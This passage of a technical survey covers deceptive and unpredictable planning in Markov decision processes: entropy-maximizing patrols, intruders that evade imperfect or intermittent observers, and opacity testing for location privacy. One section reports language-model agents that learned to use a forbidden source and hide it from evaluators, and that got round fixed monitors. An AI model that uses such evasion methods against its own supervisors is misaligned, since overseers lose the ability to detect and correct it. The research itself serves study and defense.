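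Because of the weights N(s), randomizing evenly in every state is not always best. Suppose the robot starts in a state with two actions. One ends the run, and the other leads to a second state with three exits, each of which also ends the run. If the robot randomizes evenly in both states, the first contributes 1 bit. The second contributes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits when the robot gets there, which happens half the time, so the total is 1 + 0.5 × 1.58 = 1.79 bits. If the robot instead goes on to the second state with probability 3/4, the first state contributes only 0.81 bits, but the total is

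0.81 + 0.75 × 1.58 = 2 bits.

The robot now takes each of the four paths with probability 1/4, because it favors the action that keeps more paths open. No distribution over four paths has a higher entropy. An observer who guesses the path in advance is right a quarter of the time, compared with half the time when the robot randomizes evenly. An observer who asks about one next state at a time needs 2.25 probes on average instead of 1.83.

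In larger problems, the robot finds the best policy by solving a convex program in the occupation measures x(s, a). With y(s, q) again the expected number of moves from s to q, it maximizes

−Σ y(s, q) log₂( y(s, q)/N(s) ),

which is the objective of the deception problem with the reference policy removed and the sign reversed. The constraints carry over too, with completing the task in place of reaching the private target.

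Designers write the task in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, such as "always avoid the red cells, and eventually reach the green cell and stay there". A program translates the statement into an automaton that records the robot's progress. Savas and colleagues add this record to the state, as Karabag and colleagues did for tasks with several stages.

### When there is no most unpredictable policy

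The example above has only four paths, but most robots can linger or go in circles, and then the maximum entropy may not exist. Suppose a robot can either stay in its cell or leave for good, and leaves with probability δ at each step. It spends 1/δ steps in the cell on average, so the entropy of its path is h(δ)/δ, where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin with bias δ.

| Probability of leaving at each step | Expected steps in the cell | Entropy (bits) |
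|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 11.4 |
| 0 | Never leaves | 0 |

The entropy grows without limit as δ shrinks, but is zero when δ is zero. Savas and colleagues call this case unbounded because every stationary policy has finite entropy, but for each one there is another with higher entropy. The robot always takes the same route in this example, so even a high entropy reflects only the observer's uncertainty about when it will leave.

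In the infinite case, the robot can randomize forever. For example, it might move back and forth between two rooms, tossing a coin before each move. Each toss adds entropy, so the total is infinite. The maximum entropy is finite only if the robot must end up in a cell or a fixed loop that it cannot leave.

Savas and colleagues give a fast test for telling the cases apart. It finds every set of states in which the robot could circulate forever. If the robot can randomize its next state without leaving such a set, the maximum is infinite. If it cannot do so but can leave one of the sets, the maximum is unbounded. Otherwise, the maximum is finite.

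Robots on a grid can usually return to where they were, so the maximum is rarely finite. The remedy is to require the robot to finish in at most Γ steps on average. This adds one linear constraint, Σ x(s, a) ≤ Γ, so the program remains convex. In the table's example, the best policy for Γ = 10 has 4.7 bits. The cap applies only to the average, and about 4% of runs under that policy still last more than 30 steps. A designer who needs a firm deadline would have to add a clock to the state.

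The program is tractable because the entropy of a path adds up state by state. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead considers the entropy of the robot's position at each moment, which is always finite. The aim is to keep this entropy low, so that the system stays concentrated in a few states. The paper proves that finding the lowest level a policy can maintain, even approximately, is NP-hard.

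### What the robot does with more time or a stricter task

Savas and colleagues first tested the method on a grid where the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips to one side. It must reach a green cell with certainty and avoid several red ones. The fastest policy takes about 14 steps on average. With Γ = 14, the robot has no time to spare and follows only the shortest paths. With Γ = 60, it wanders over much more of the grid. Solving the program took two to three minutes.

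Savas and colleagues also tested how the task affects a robot's predictability, using five tasks on another grid where the robot never slips. In the first, the robot must reach a target while avoiding red cells. Each later task adds a region to visit on the way, so the fifth requires the robot to visit four regions in order. As the tasks became stricter, the entropy fell and the observer needed fewer probes to follow the path. The drop was steepest for the last two tasks, which force the robot along an S-shaped route.

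The time limit accounts for part of this drop. Savas and colleagues set it at Γ = 33 for all five tasks, which is the shortest expected time for the fifth. The robot could use many steps for detours in the first task but none in the fifth. With a higher limit, it would presumably be less exposed in the fifth task.

Savas and colleagues then compared their method with BRLP on a random MDP with 200 states, each with eight possible successors. The robot had to reach a target and avoid three unsafe states, which it could do with probability 0.75 at best. When the required probability of success was only 0.5, an observer needed twice as many probes to follow a robot using their method as one using BRLP. As the required probability rose, the robot became easier to predict.

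The comparison somewhat favors the newer method because the observer in this test predicts the next state. Savas and colleagues optimize the unpredictability of states, while BRLP randomizes actions. Still, BRLP has lost most of its speed advantage, taking up to 92 seconds on these problems compared with 150 for the full convex program.

### Patrols that never end

A patrol has no final state, and if it keeps randomizing, its total entropy is infinite whether it randomizes well or badly. Total entropy therefore cannot rank two such patrols. Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, use the entropy rate instead, which is the average entropy per step in the long run:

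rate = Σ π(s) · L(s).

Here π(s) is the long-run fraction of time the robot spends in state s. Maximizing the rate is also a convex program, with these fractions in place of expected visits.

The robot may also have to decide which part of its environment to stay in. Chen and colleagues compute the highest rate the robot can achieve in each part where it could carry out its task forever. They start with the parts it cannot leave and work backward, comparing the value of staying with the value of moving on at each stage.

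In an example from Chen and colleagues, a robot moves among five regions joined by one-way passages and must keep returning to certain cells to communicate with its base. It settles in two connected regions rather than a single smaller one, because more space allows a higher entropy rate. An observer needs an average of 2.56 probes per step to follow it, against a theoretical limit of 2.8 for five equally likely moves. Under a policy that maximizes total entropy instead, the robot eventually behaves deterministically and the observer needs no probes.

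The best policy gives every move equal probability only near the center of a region. Elsewhere it favors some moves, presumably for the same reason that a probability of 3/4 beat an even split in the example with four paths. The entropy rate is a long-run average, so what the robot does before it settles doesn't affect it. Chen and colleagues suggest using the method of Savas and colleagues for that initial period.

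### An intruder who watches one location

Maximizing the entropy rate is sensible if the adversary follows the robot everywhere, but an intruder who wants to break into a particular building sees only when the robot comes and goes. Duan and Bullo (2020) explain in *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* that if the robot follows a fixed tour, such an intruder can defeat the patrol by attacking just after the robot leaves. For this case they recommend return-time entropy, which measures uncertainty about how long the robot will be away, averaged over locations according to how often the robot visits them.

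The two measures lead to different patrols. *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance* (2018) compares three on a 4×4 grid, all with the same visit frequencies:

| The patrol maximizes | Entropy rate (nats per step) | Average steps to reach a random location |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate | 1.40 | 31 |
| Return-time entropy | 0.95 | 16 |
| Speed | 0.22 | 10 |

The simulated intruder learns the distribution of return times at one location and waits for the safest moment to attack. When the attack was short or moderately long, the patrol with the highest return-time entropy caught the intruder most often. The patrol with the highest entropy rate did only moderately well, because much of its randomness is in turns the intruder never sees and it takes twice as long to get around.

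The best amount of randomness also depends on the intruder's penalty for being caught. According to *Patrol Security Game* (2024), the defender should return as quickly as possible if there is no penalty, while a more random schedule can help when the penalty is high. Average return times can hide long gaps between visits. A robot that alternates between two sites returns to each every two steps. A robot that stays where it is 99% of the time and otherwise switches has the same average return time, but it leaves the other site unguarded for about 100 steps at a stretch. *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (2022) therefore has the defender minimize the expected damage done before it discovers an attack.

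### An observer who is still learning the policy

Paruchuri and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the robot's policy. In *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018) instead consider an observer who has to learn the policy by watching the robot's moves in certain states and estimating how likely each move is.

They measure what the observer learns with Fisher information, a statistical quantity that limits how accurately anyone can estimate a parameter from data. If an event has probability p, one observation of whether it happens carries Fisher information 1/(p(1 − p)). By the Cramér–Rao inequality, the variance of any unbiased estimate is at least the reciprocal, p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, so an even choice is the hardest to estimate. For a state with several possible successors, Karabag and colleagues define the information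 in one move as

ι(s) = 1 / Σ P(q|s)(1 − P(q|s)),

where the sum runs over the possible next states q. Two equally likely successors give ι = 2, and a 90–10 split gives 5.6. The robot minimizes the expected total, Σ N(s) · ι(s), while reaching its target with a required probability. This problem is convex as well.

A deterministic choice is assigned infinite information on the grounds that a single observation gives the exact probabilities. This exaggerates the danger, because an observer who has seen the robot turn left once cannot tell that it always turns left.

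Visiting a random state more often helps a robot that maximizes entropy but hurts one that minimizes Fisher information, because each visit adds entropy and also gives the observer another sample. In the example with four paths, the robot that maximizes entropy goes on to the state with three exits with probability 0.75. The robot that minimizes Fisher information does so with probability 0.41, assuming the observer sees both choices.

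The same difference appeared on an 11×11 grid. With Γ = 15, the policy that maximizes entropy behaved much like the one that minimizes information. With Γ = 60 or 120, it made the robot roam through the observed cells. Each path was hard to predict, but the observer saw enough moves to estimate the probabilities well.

A robot can reveal little about its individual moves and still reveal a larger pattern. Karabag and colleagues also simulated four regions connected by bridges, and found that the robot always left a region by the same bridge. An observer who only wanted to know which bridge to guard would have learned it quickly. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for predictable exits, which raised the expected number of observed moves from 82 to 98.

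Their method assumes that the robot's policy is stationary, so that there are fixed probabilities to estimate. It does not cover policies that change from time to time, which could make old observations useless or misleading.

### Unpredictable routes and hidden goals

Entropy counts all uncertainty about the route equally. If the four paths in the earlier example all lead to the same warehouse, the route still has 2 bits of entropy, even though the observer knows the destination from the start. The observer also knows the destination in the grid experiments of Savas and colleagues, because it knows the task.

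An observer who does not know the robot's destination can often infer it despite random movement. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) models an observer who expects the robot to prefer low-cost paths to its goal but allows for some inefficiency, so that the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) uses a similar model. If the cost of each step does not depend on the goal, the observer tells the goals apart by how much closer the robot has come to each one, and the cost of the path so far makes no difference. Suppose two goals are each 10 steps away, and the robot is later 2 steps from one and 12 from the other. The observer will suspect the nearer goal just as strongly after 20 steps of wandering as after 8 direct ones.

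A robot can hide its goal from this observer without randomness. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), the robot heads for the line of points equally distant from the true goal and a false one, then follows it for a while before turning toward the true goal. Until it turns, its progress favors neither goal. This works only if the observer doesn't know the policy, since an observer who knew that the robot always took this route would know the goal immediately.

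Random movement can also attract attention. Suppose ordinary robots in the four-path example take the action that ends the run 97% of the time and use each of the three exits 1% of the time. A guard who stops every robot that heads for an exit will stop ordinary robots 3% of the time and the entropy-maximizing robot 75% of the time. To blend in, the robot would have to keep its KL divergence low relative to ordinary behavior, which has an entropy of only 0.24 bits. If the guard already expects erratic movement, as with a robot vacuum cleaner, the robot can be unpredictable without looking suspicious.

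## An intruder that exploits limited sensors

A supervisor who sees every state always knows when an agent reaches its private target, however well the agent disguises its route. But most real surveillance has gaps, because sensors cover only part of a site, sometimes miss what is in front of them, and may not distinguish one location from another. An intruder who knows about these gaps can plan a route that exploits them.

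### A limit on the detection probability

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Covert Planning against Imperfect Observers*, consider an intruder who wants to pass for a normal user. The observer knows the reference policy that normal users follow, and receives noisy readings of what the agent does. The observer applies a likelihood-ratio test to the readings Y and flags the agent if the logarithm of the ratio exceeds a threshold ε. The intruder collects as much reward as it can while satisfying

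Pr( ln( P_intruder(Y) / P_reference(Y) ) > ε ) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the detection probability when the intruder follows its own policy. Ma and colleagues assume an informed observer, as the test requires.

Minimizing KL divergence controls only the average of this log ratio. Here the constraint limits how often the ratio crosses the threshold, so the designer can choose the acceptable risk directly.

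Under either policy, the readings form a hidden Markov model. The agent's state changes as a Markov chain that the observer cannot see, and each state and action produces a reading at random. Several paths can produce the same readings, so the observer has to add up their probabilities. Take the three-state system with the unreliable red and blue sensors, and suppose the reference policy chooses between a and b with equal probability in q0. A normal user then stays in q0 for both steps in a quarter of runs, leaves on the second step in another quarter, and leaves on the first step in half. The probability of three blank readings is

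0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5.

An intruder who always leaves at once produces three blanks with probability 0.25. The ratio is therefore 0.5, and the blanks count slightly in the intruder's favor.

The observer can compute the probability of a sequence of readings without listing every path, which would take exponentially long. For each state, the observer keeps one number, the joint probability of the readings so far and of the agent being in that state now. Each new reading updates these numbers, and their sum after the last reading is the probability of the whole sequence.

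The intruder has no such shortcut for choosing its policy, because when states are hidden from the supervisor, how incriminating a reading is depends on all the readings before it. The log ratio splits into one term per step only when the supervisor sees every state, as in the problem Karabag and colleagues solved with a convex program.

### Why memory helps

Memory does not help an agent whose supervisor sees every state and assigns a Markov policy, but Ma and colleagues prove that it can help against an observer with limited sensors. Their example has two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, heads and tails. In state 1, heads keeps the agent there and tails moves it to state 2. In state 2, heads returns it to state 1 half the time, and tails keeps it in state 2. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it plays heads and ends up in state 1.

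The observer sees the actions but not the states. Normal users choose heads or tails as if tossing a fair coin. The intruder starts in state 1 and takes two actions. The observer flags the sequence if both are heads, and the intruder must keep the probability of this at or below ρ.

Suppose the intruder uses a Markov policy that plays heads with probability p₁ in state 1 and p₂ in state 2. Two heads earn 2, heads followed by tails earns 1, and tails followed by heads earns 1 half of the time. The expected reward is

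2p₁² + p₁(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₁)p₂/2,

which is largest when p₂ = 1 and then equals p₁² + (1 + p₁)/2. The probability of two heads is p₁², so p₁ can be at most √ρ. The best Markov policy therefore earns ρ + (1 + √ρ)/2, or 0.64 when ρ = 0.04.

An intruder with memory can play heads first and then again with probability ρ. It earns 1 + ρ, or 1.04, and produces two heads with probability exactly ρ. Its advantage over the best Markov policy is (1 − √ρ)/2, which is positive for every ρ below 1. The intruder makes both choices in state 1, which does not record whether the observer has already seen a head. A Markov policy must therefore use the same probability each time, so it cannot copy this plan. Ma and colleagues extend the argument to longer sequences by changing only the last two actions.

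The observer in this proof only counts heads, which is a much weaker test than the likelihood-ratio test in the main problem. The intruder with memory produces heads followed by tails 96% of the time, compared with 25% for a normal user, so an observer who knew this would flag that sequence instead.

Memory still helps against the stronger test. Suppose the observer flags any sequence that is more than twice as likely under the intruder's policy as under the reference policy, and α is below one half. Normal users produce each of the four sequences with probability 1/4, so the intruder must keep the probability of each sequence at or below 1/2. With memory, it can play heads and then toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5. A Markov policy must satisfy p₁² ≤ 1/2 and earns at most 1.35.

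### How the intruder searches for a policy

Ma and colleagues nevertheless search only among Markov policies, because there are too many ways to design a memory. They give each action in each state an adjustable score, and make the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. They then combine the reward and the constraint into one quantity,

expected reward + λ(α − detection probability),

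where λ acts as a price on detection. The search adjusts the policy and the price in turn:

1. Simulate 800 runs of the current policy, together with the sensor readings they produce.
2. Compute the likelihood ratio for each run's readings and note which runs the observer would flag.
3. Adjust the scores, in 20 batches, to make rewarding runs more likely and flagged runs less likely.
4. Raise λ if the observer flags more than a fraction α of the runs, and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

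The simulated runs come from the old policy and become misleading if the new one is very different, so the third step also penalizes the KL divergence between the two.

The search finds a local optimum at best, and Ma and colleagues do not prove that it converges. Its gradient treats the set of flagged sequences as fixed, although a change in the policy can move a sequence across the threshold. The gradient therefore omits the gain from making a common sequence slightly less suspicious, which might be large. The final detection probabilities come from simulation, so this flaw can reduce the intruder's reward but does not make the reported risk wrong.

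### What hiding costs on a grid

Ma and colleagues tested the method on a 10×10 grid where the intruder and the normal user have different goals. Reaching the goal earns 20, each move costs 0.2, and some cells carry a penalty of 2. Rewards are discounted by 5% per step. The researchers varied the probability that the agent slips to either side of its intended direction.

Three sensors each cover part of the grid. A sensor registers an agent at its own location with probability 0.8. This probability falls by 0.05 for each cell of distance, and by another 0.1 or 0.2 in cells whose surroundings help to conceal the agent. The observer learns only which sensors registered something at each step.

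Without the constraint, the observer flagged the intruder's best policy about 99% of the time at every noise level. A more random policy with nearly the same reward still had a detection probability of about 73%. The researchers then required a detection probability of at most α = 0.2:

| Probability of slipping to each side | Reward without the limit | Reward with the limit | Reported loss | Detection probability with the limit |
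|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.76 | 6.3 | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| 0.10 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 9% | 0.089 |
| 0.15 | 4.2 | 3.47 | 18% | 0.088 |

(Losses calculated from the rounded rewards are slightly smaller than the reported losses.) The intruder keeps most of its reward, so it must usually reach its goal without the observer flagging it. This was impossible on the fully observed grid.

Hiding may reduce the intruder's reward even less than the table indicates. At the two higher noise levels, the detection probability was less than half the allowed limit, and λ had fallen to zero. The intruder could probably have earned more reward by taking more risk, but the search stopped after 400 iterations, which took about 24 hours.

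The guarantee applies only to a single threshold. Ma and colleagues set ε = 3 to represent an observer who tolerates a fairly high rate of false alarms, but this threshold allows few. Since e³ is about 20, the observer flags a sequence only if it is at least 20 times as likely under the intruder's policy as under the reference policy. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most a twentieth of the detection probability, or under 1% when the constraint holds. An observer who tolerated more false alarms would choose a lower threshold and catch the intruder more often.

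Suppose the intruder produced only sequences that are exactly 20 times as likely under its own policy as under normal behavior. The ratio would stay just under the threshold, so this test would never flag the intruder. An observer who flagged all of those sequences would catch it every time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. A low KL divergence gives a weaker numerical bound, but that bound applies to every possible test.

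The constraint is also defined on the ratio for the complete run, so an observer who computes the ratio after every reading might flag the intruder partway through, even if later readings would have looked normal. The intruder must also know how noisy the environment is, since a policy tuned to one noise level can exceed the limit at another.

### The price of exploiting partial observation

By the data-processing inequality, limiting what the supervisor observes can never make the agent easier to detect. But Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2023), in *Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception*, prove that finding the best deceptive policy is NP-hard when the supervisor only partially observes the agent.

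As an approximation, Karabag and colleagues consider mixture policies, in which the agent chooses one of several policies at random before the run and follows it throughout. The probability of each sequence of readings is then a weighted average of its probabilities under the separate policies. Choosing the weights is a convex problem, and they give an algorithm that converges to the best mixture.

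How much the intruder loses depends on which policies it can mix. In the coin example with ρ = 0.04, an intruder that mixes "heads, then tails" with "heads, then heads" can earn the full 1.04. If it can mix only deterministic Markov policies, it earns at most 0.56, which is less than the 0.64 that the best single Markov policy earns.

The difficulty disappears if neither the agent's movements nor the supervisor's readings involve chance. For this case, the same researchers give a randomized algorithm that produces a path in polynomial time and attains the optimum.

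### Reaching the goal with certainty

*On Almost-Sure Intention Deception Planning that Exploits Imperfect Observers* (Fu, 2022) sets a stricter requirement. The intruder must reach its goal with probability one and produce only sensor readings that a normal user could have produced. The observer has no reference policy. It knows only normal users' goal, and assumes they take only actions from which they can still reach that goal with probability one.

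The observer keeps a list of the states a normal user could be in, given its observations so far. After each reading, it works out which states could follow from those on the list and deletes any that don't fit the reading. If the list becomes empty, the intruder is exposed. Fu adds this list to the intruder's own state, which turns the deception problem into an ordinary problem of reaching the goal without ever letting the list become empty.

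Fu's example has a starting state 1, three further states, a goal for users and a goal for the intruder. The observer cannot distinguish state 2 from state 3, or state 4 from the intruder's goal. The actions have these effects:

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | 4 or the users' goal |
| 3 | 4 | The intruder's goal |

A normal user in state 3 never takes b, because there is no way back from the intruder's goal. If the observer sees the actions, an intruder who takes b twice exposes itself, because the first b shows that it is in state 3, where no normal user would take b again. The intruder should instead take a to reach state 2, and keep taking a until chance moves it to state 3. The observer cannot tell when this happens. When the intruder then takes b, the observer concludes that a normal user has moved from state 2 to state 4,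 so its list wrongly contains only state 4.

If the observer cannot see the actions, the intruder can take b twice. The observer assumes that a normal user took b and then a.

Fu also tested the method on a 5×5 grid with sensors that switch on and off at random. When the observer could not see actions, the intruder could be sure of succeeding undetected from five or eight of the 25 cells, depending on the sensors. When the observer could see actions, no starting cell allowed this under two of the three sensor layouts. The same was true of the third layout when its sensors reported exact positions. For a site like this one, recording what people do may therefore be more useful than adding sensors that record where they are.

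The number of lists can grow exponentially with the number of states, and 25 cells have over 33 million subsets, but few of them arise in practice. The enlarged models in these tests had at most 1,339 states, and the computer solved each in less than half a second.

Fu's requirement does not involve probabilities, so a sequence that a normal user would produce once in a million runs counts as safe even if the intruder produces it every time. An observer who knew how often normal users produce each sequence could therefore catch an intruder that Fu's observer would miss. The protection also lasts only until the intruder reaches its goal, because what the observer sees afterward may no longer fit a normal user.

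### A supervisor who checks occasionally

Some supervisors can see everything but check only occasionally. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each check comes between L and U steps after the previous one. If every gap in this range is equally likely and no check has happened since the last one, the chance of a check at step k is 1/(U − k + 1) for k from L to U. With L = 3 and U = 6, no check can happen in the first two steps. The chance is then 1/4 on the third step, 1/3 on the fourth, 1/2 on the fifth and 1 on the sixth.

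The agent does not know when it was last checked, so it estimates the chance of a check from the time elapsed and from any delayed signs that one took place. It multiplies this chance by the evidence that a check would produce on average:

chance of a check × [ ln( d(s)/d_R(s) ) + KL(π(·|s)‖R(·|s)) ].

Here d(s) is the probability that the agent would be in state s at that time under its own policy π, and d_R(s) is the same probability under the reference policy R. The first term in the brackets measures how suspicious the agent's location is, and the second measures how suspicious its action is. While it learns, the agent uses this quantity to decide how closely to follow R. It follows R closely when a check is likely and pursues its own goal otherwise.

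The location term matters because an agent that wanders off between checks cannot always get back before the next one, and acting normally in the wrong place is still suspicious. The researchers tested the method on a real boat and drone, and report high success with evidence consistent with the supervisor's expectations.

Adding up the evidence from separate checks can understate the risk of detection. Suppose a supervisor sees a boat at one harbor and, a few minutes later, at another. Each location may be normal at the time, but no boat on the assigned route could have traveled between them so quickly. A supervisor who compares successive checks would notice this, but Puthumanaillam and colleagues calculate the evidence from each check separately.

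### A defender who looks in the wrong place

An observer may also have to choose which sensors to use. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) studies a defender that chooses sensors based on the policy it expects its opponent to follow. For each state, the defender multiplies its uncertainty about whether the game is in that state by how much its choice of action would matter there. It then selects the sensors that most reduce the sum of these products. If the defender is right about the opponent's policy, it does nearly as well as it would if it saw everything.

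In one example, an attacker on an 11×11 grid tries to reach the top row as far as possible from a defender who moves along that row. At each step, the defender can measure either the attacker's horizontal position or its vertical position. A fully informed defender could follow any early sideways move, so an attacker playing the standard optimal strategy saves its sideways moves for the end. The defender therefore measures the vertical position during the early steps, and a deceptive attacker moves sideways then.

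The defender's score is minus the final distance between the players, discounted over time. It is −0.894 when both players see everything and −0.958 when the defender has limited sensors but the attacker plays as expected. When the attacker exploits the defender's expectations, the score falls to −2.876.

Later in the game, the defender starts to measure the horizontal position and usually gets accurate readings, but it treats them as noise because it still believes that the attacker has not moved sideways. To correct this mistake, the defender would have to doubt its model of the attacker as well as its estimate of the attacker's position.

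Karabag and colleagues prove that an attacker who exploits the defender in this way never does worse on average than in the game where both players see everything. But they assume that the attacker knows every reading the defender receives, which would be hard to arrange in practice.

### An observer who does not suspect deception

The defender in the grid game is vulnerable because its model of the attacker is wrong. *Detection-averse optimal and receding-horizon control for Markov decision processes* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) bases a control method on a similar error. The observer knows the agent's task and assumes that the agent performs it in the most rewarding way, unaware that the agent is also trying to hide its location. The observer calculates a probability for each location from noisy readings, and the agent's penalty equals the probability assigned to its true location.

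Unlike an entropy penalty, this penalty is low when the observer is certain of the wrong location. An informed observer cannot be misled this badly, because its probabilities are correct on average. If it assigns probability o(x) to each location x, the average probability it assigns to the true location is Σ o(x)², which is at least 1/n for n locations. Against an observer with a false model, the agent can sometimes push this average to nearly zero.

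In a three-state example, Li and colleagues found that the agent could lower the observer's average belief in its true state by more than 0.15 while losing less than 0.1 in average reward per step. The largest possible reduction in belief was about 0.3.

An agent that strays too far from the expected behavior may produce a reading that the observer thought impossible, which could reveal that the agent is hiding. Li and colleagues therefore forbid any action that might lead to such a reading. They still allow very unlikely readings, so, as with Fu's requirement, an observer who tracked probabilities might become suspicious long before seeing a reading it thought impossible.

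*Deception in Optimal Control* (2018) takes a more general approach with belief-induced rewards, which depend on the adversary's beliefs as well as on the state and action. These rewards can describe agents with many different aims. For example, a delivery robot might earn a bonus when thieves believe it is going somewhere else, while a patrol might benefit if burglars believe it is nearby.

How hard these problems are to solve depends on how the observer forms its beliefs. Li and colleagues model an observer whose beliefs depend on the whole history of readings, so the agent has to plan over every possible combination of its own state and the observer's beliefs. When there are many states, Li and colleagues use an approximation that looks only a few steps ahead.

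The problem is much easier if the observer's beliefs depend only on the agent's current location. This is true of the observer in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, who weights each goal by the exponential of the agent's progress toward it. With two equally likely goals, moving one unit closer to one and one unit farther from the other raises the belief in the first from 50% to about 88%. The agent can calculate these beliefs for every location in advance, so a belief-induced reward becomes an ordinary reward for each location. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses linear programming to find deceptive strategies for an observer of this general kind, and includes a case study on the streets of Manhattan with real travel times.

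### Evaluators who see only part of an AI agent's run

People who evaluate AI agents often judge the final result without examining the steps that led to it. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on such judgments can reward an agent for hiding what it did. In a search task, ordinary training for success led small language models to use a forbidden source of answers almost every time. The paper proposes training a second model, the monitor, which reads the complete record of a run and is rewarded for exposing deception. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's accusations and penalizes the agent when the evidence supports them. If the penalties outweigh the gains from deception and the verifier's errors are small enough, the agent is honest in every equilibrium of the game between agent and monitor. In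 the experiments, use of the forbidden source fell to zero, although some deception remained in a role-playing task. Monitors that did not keep learning were less reliable because agents eventually found ways around them. Since the monitor relies on the record, the method cannot help when the information that evaluators lack was never recorded.

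## A phone user's secret location: testing for opacity

Fu's observer keeps a list of the states a normal user could be in, and exposes the intruder if the list becomes empty. Designers who test a system for opacity use the same kind of list. They work out every list the observer could arrive at and check whether any contains only secret states. They need to know which moves are possible and what the observer sees, but not the probabilities.

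In *Ensuring Privacy in Location-Based Services*, Wu, Sankararaman and Lafortune (2014) apply this test to people who query a location-based service from their phones. A trusted intermediary called an anonymizer replaces each user's exact position with a larger region. The observer is the server that answers the queries. It has the map and information about how people usually walk around, but receives only the regions.

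Wu's dissertation, *Verification and Enforcement of Opacity Security Properties in Discrete Event Systems* (2014), works through an example with eight places on the University of Michigan campus, numbered 0 to 7. Place 6 is the Cancer Center, which will be the secret here. The anonymizer groups the places into four regions, A to D, with two places in each. Users send a query just before each move, so the server sees the region they are leaving. The following moves reproduce the server's estimates in Wu's example:

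| Query | Sent from | Next place |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 or 3 |
| a | 1 | 0 or 2 |
| b | 2 | 1 or 3 |
| b | 3 | 0, 2 or 4 |
| c | 4 | 3 or 5 |
| c | 5 | 4 or 6 |
| d | 6 | 4 or 7 |
| d | 7 | 6 |

A phone user can be modeled as a finite automaton, the standard model of a discrete-event system. Places are the states, queries are the events, and the user can start in any place.

### Five definitions of opacity

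*Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) surveys definitions of opacity that differ in what must stay uncertain: whether a secret state is occupied now, was occupied earlier or will be occupied later. The campus violates all five main definitions.

- **Current-state opacity:** The server can never be sure that the user is at place 6 now. The queries c, d, d violate this. A user can send c and then d only by moving from 5 to 6. To send another d, the user must go on to 7, and the only way out of 7 is back to 6.
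- **Initial-state opacity:** The server can never be sure that the user started at 6. The queries d, c violate this, because 6 is the only place from which a user can move from region D to region C.
- **K-step opacity:** The server can never be sure that the user is at 6 or was there at any point in the last K queries. The queries c, d violate this for K = 1. The user is now at 4 or 7, but must have been at 6 one query earlier.
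- **Infinite-step opacity:** The server can never become sure of a visit to 6, however much later. Four d's followed by a c violate this. During the d's, the user is alternating between 6 and 7, but the server cannot tell which came first. The c shows that the last d came from 6, so the user must also have been at 6 after the first query. The server learns this four queries after the visit. Any longer even number of d's would delay the discovery further, so no fixed K covers every case.
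- **Language-based opacity:** The secret is a set of whole runs instead of a place. Suppose the secret is that the user visited 6 more than once, which might suggest a course of treatment. The queries d, d, d, c violate this, because they can come only from a user who went from 6 to 7, back to 6 and then to 4.

A sixth notion, initial-and-final-state opacity, protects pairs of starting and ending states, such as the sender and receiver of a message.

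K-step opacity is the same as current-state opacity when K is zero, and becomes stricter as K grows. According to *K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2021), a finite automaton with n states is infinite-step opaque exactly when it is K-step opaque for K = 2ⁿ − 2, so larger values of K make the condition no stricter. For the campus, this value is 254.

All of these definitions require every secret run to look like some non-secret one. *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2026) also considers weak opacity, which requires this of only some secret runs. The campus is weakly opaque because a user who has just moved from 5 to 6 could, as far as the server knows, be at 3, 4 or 5. Weak opacity does not protect a user who sends c, d, d.

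### Building the observer automaton

To test for current-state opacity, the designer builds an observer automaton, whose states are the server's possible estimates of where the user is. The procedure is called the subset construction:

1. Start with every place where the user could begin, which here is all eight.
2. For each query, keep only the places that could have sent it, and replace them with the places the user could move to next.
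3. Do the same for every new estimate, until no new ones appear.

For example, query c must come from location 4 or 5, and the user then moves to 3, 4, 5 or 6. If query d comes next, the user must have been at 6 and is now at 4 or 7. After another d, the user must have been at 7 and is now at 6. If users could also move without sending a query, the designer would add to each estimate every location they could reach that way.

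Each row below gives one of the campus's twelve estimates and the estimate that follows each query. A dash marks an impossible query.

| Current estimate | After a | After b | After c | After d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight places | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | – | – |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 5 | – |
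| 3, 4, 5, 6 | – | 0, 2, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 7 |
| 4, 6, 7 | – | – | 3, 5 | 4, 6, 7 |
| 3, 5 | – | 0, 2, 4 | 4, 6 | – |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | – |
| 4, 7 | – | – | 3, 5 | 6 |
| 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 2, 4 | – | – |
| 4, 6 | – | – | 3, 5 | 4, 7 |
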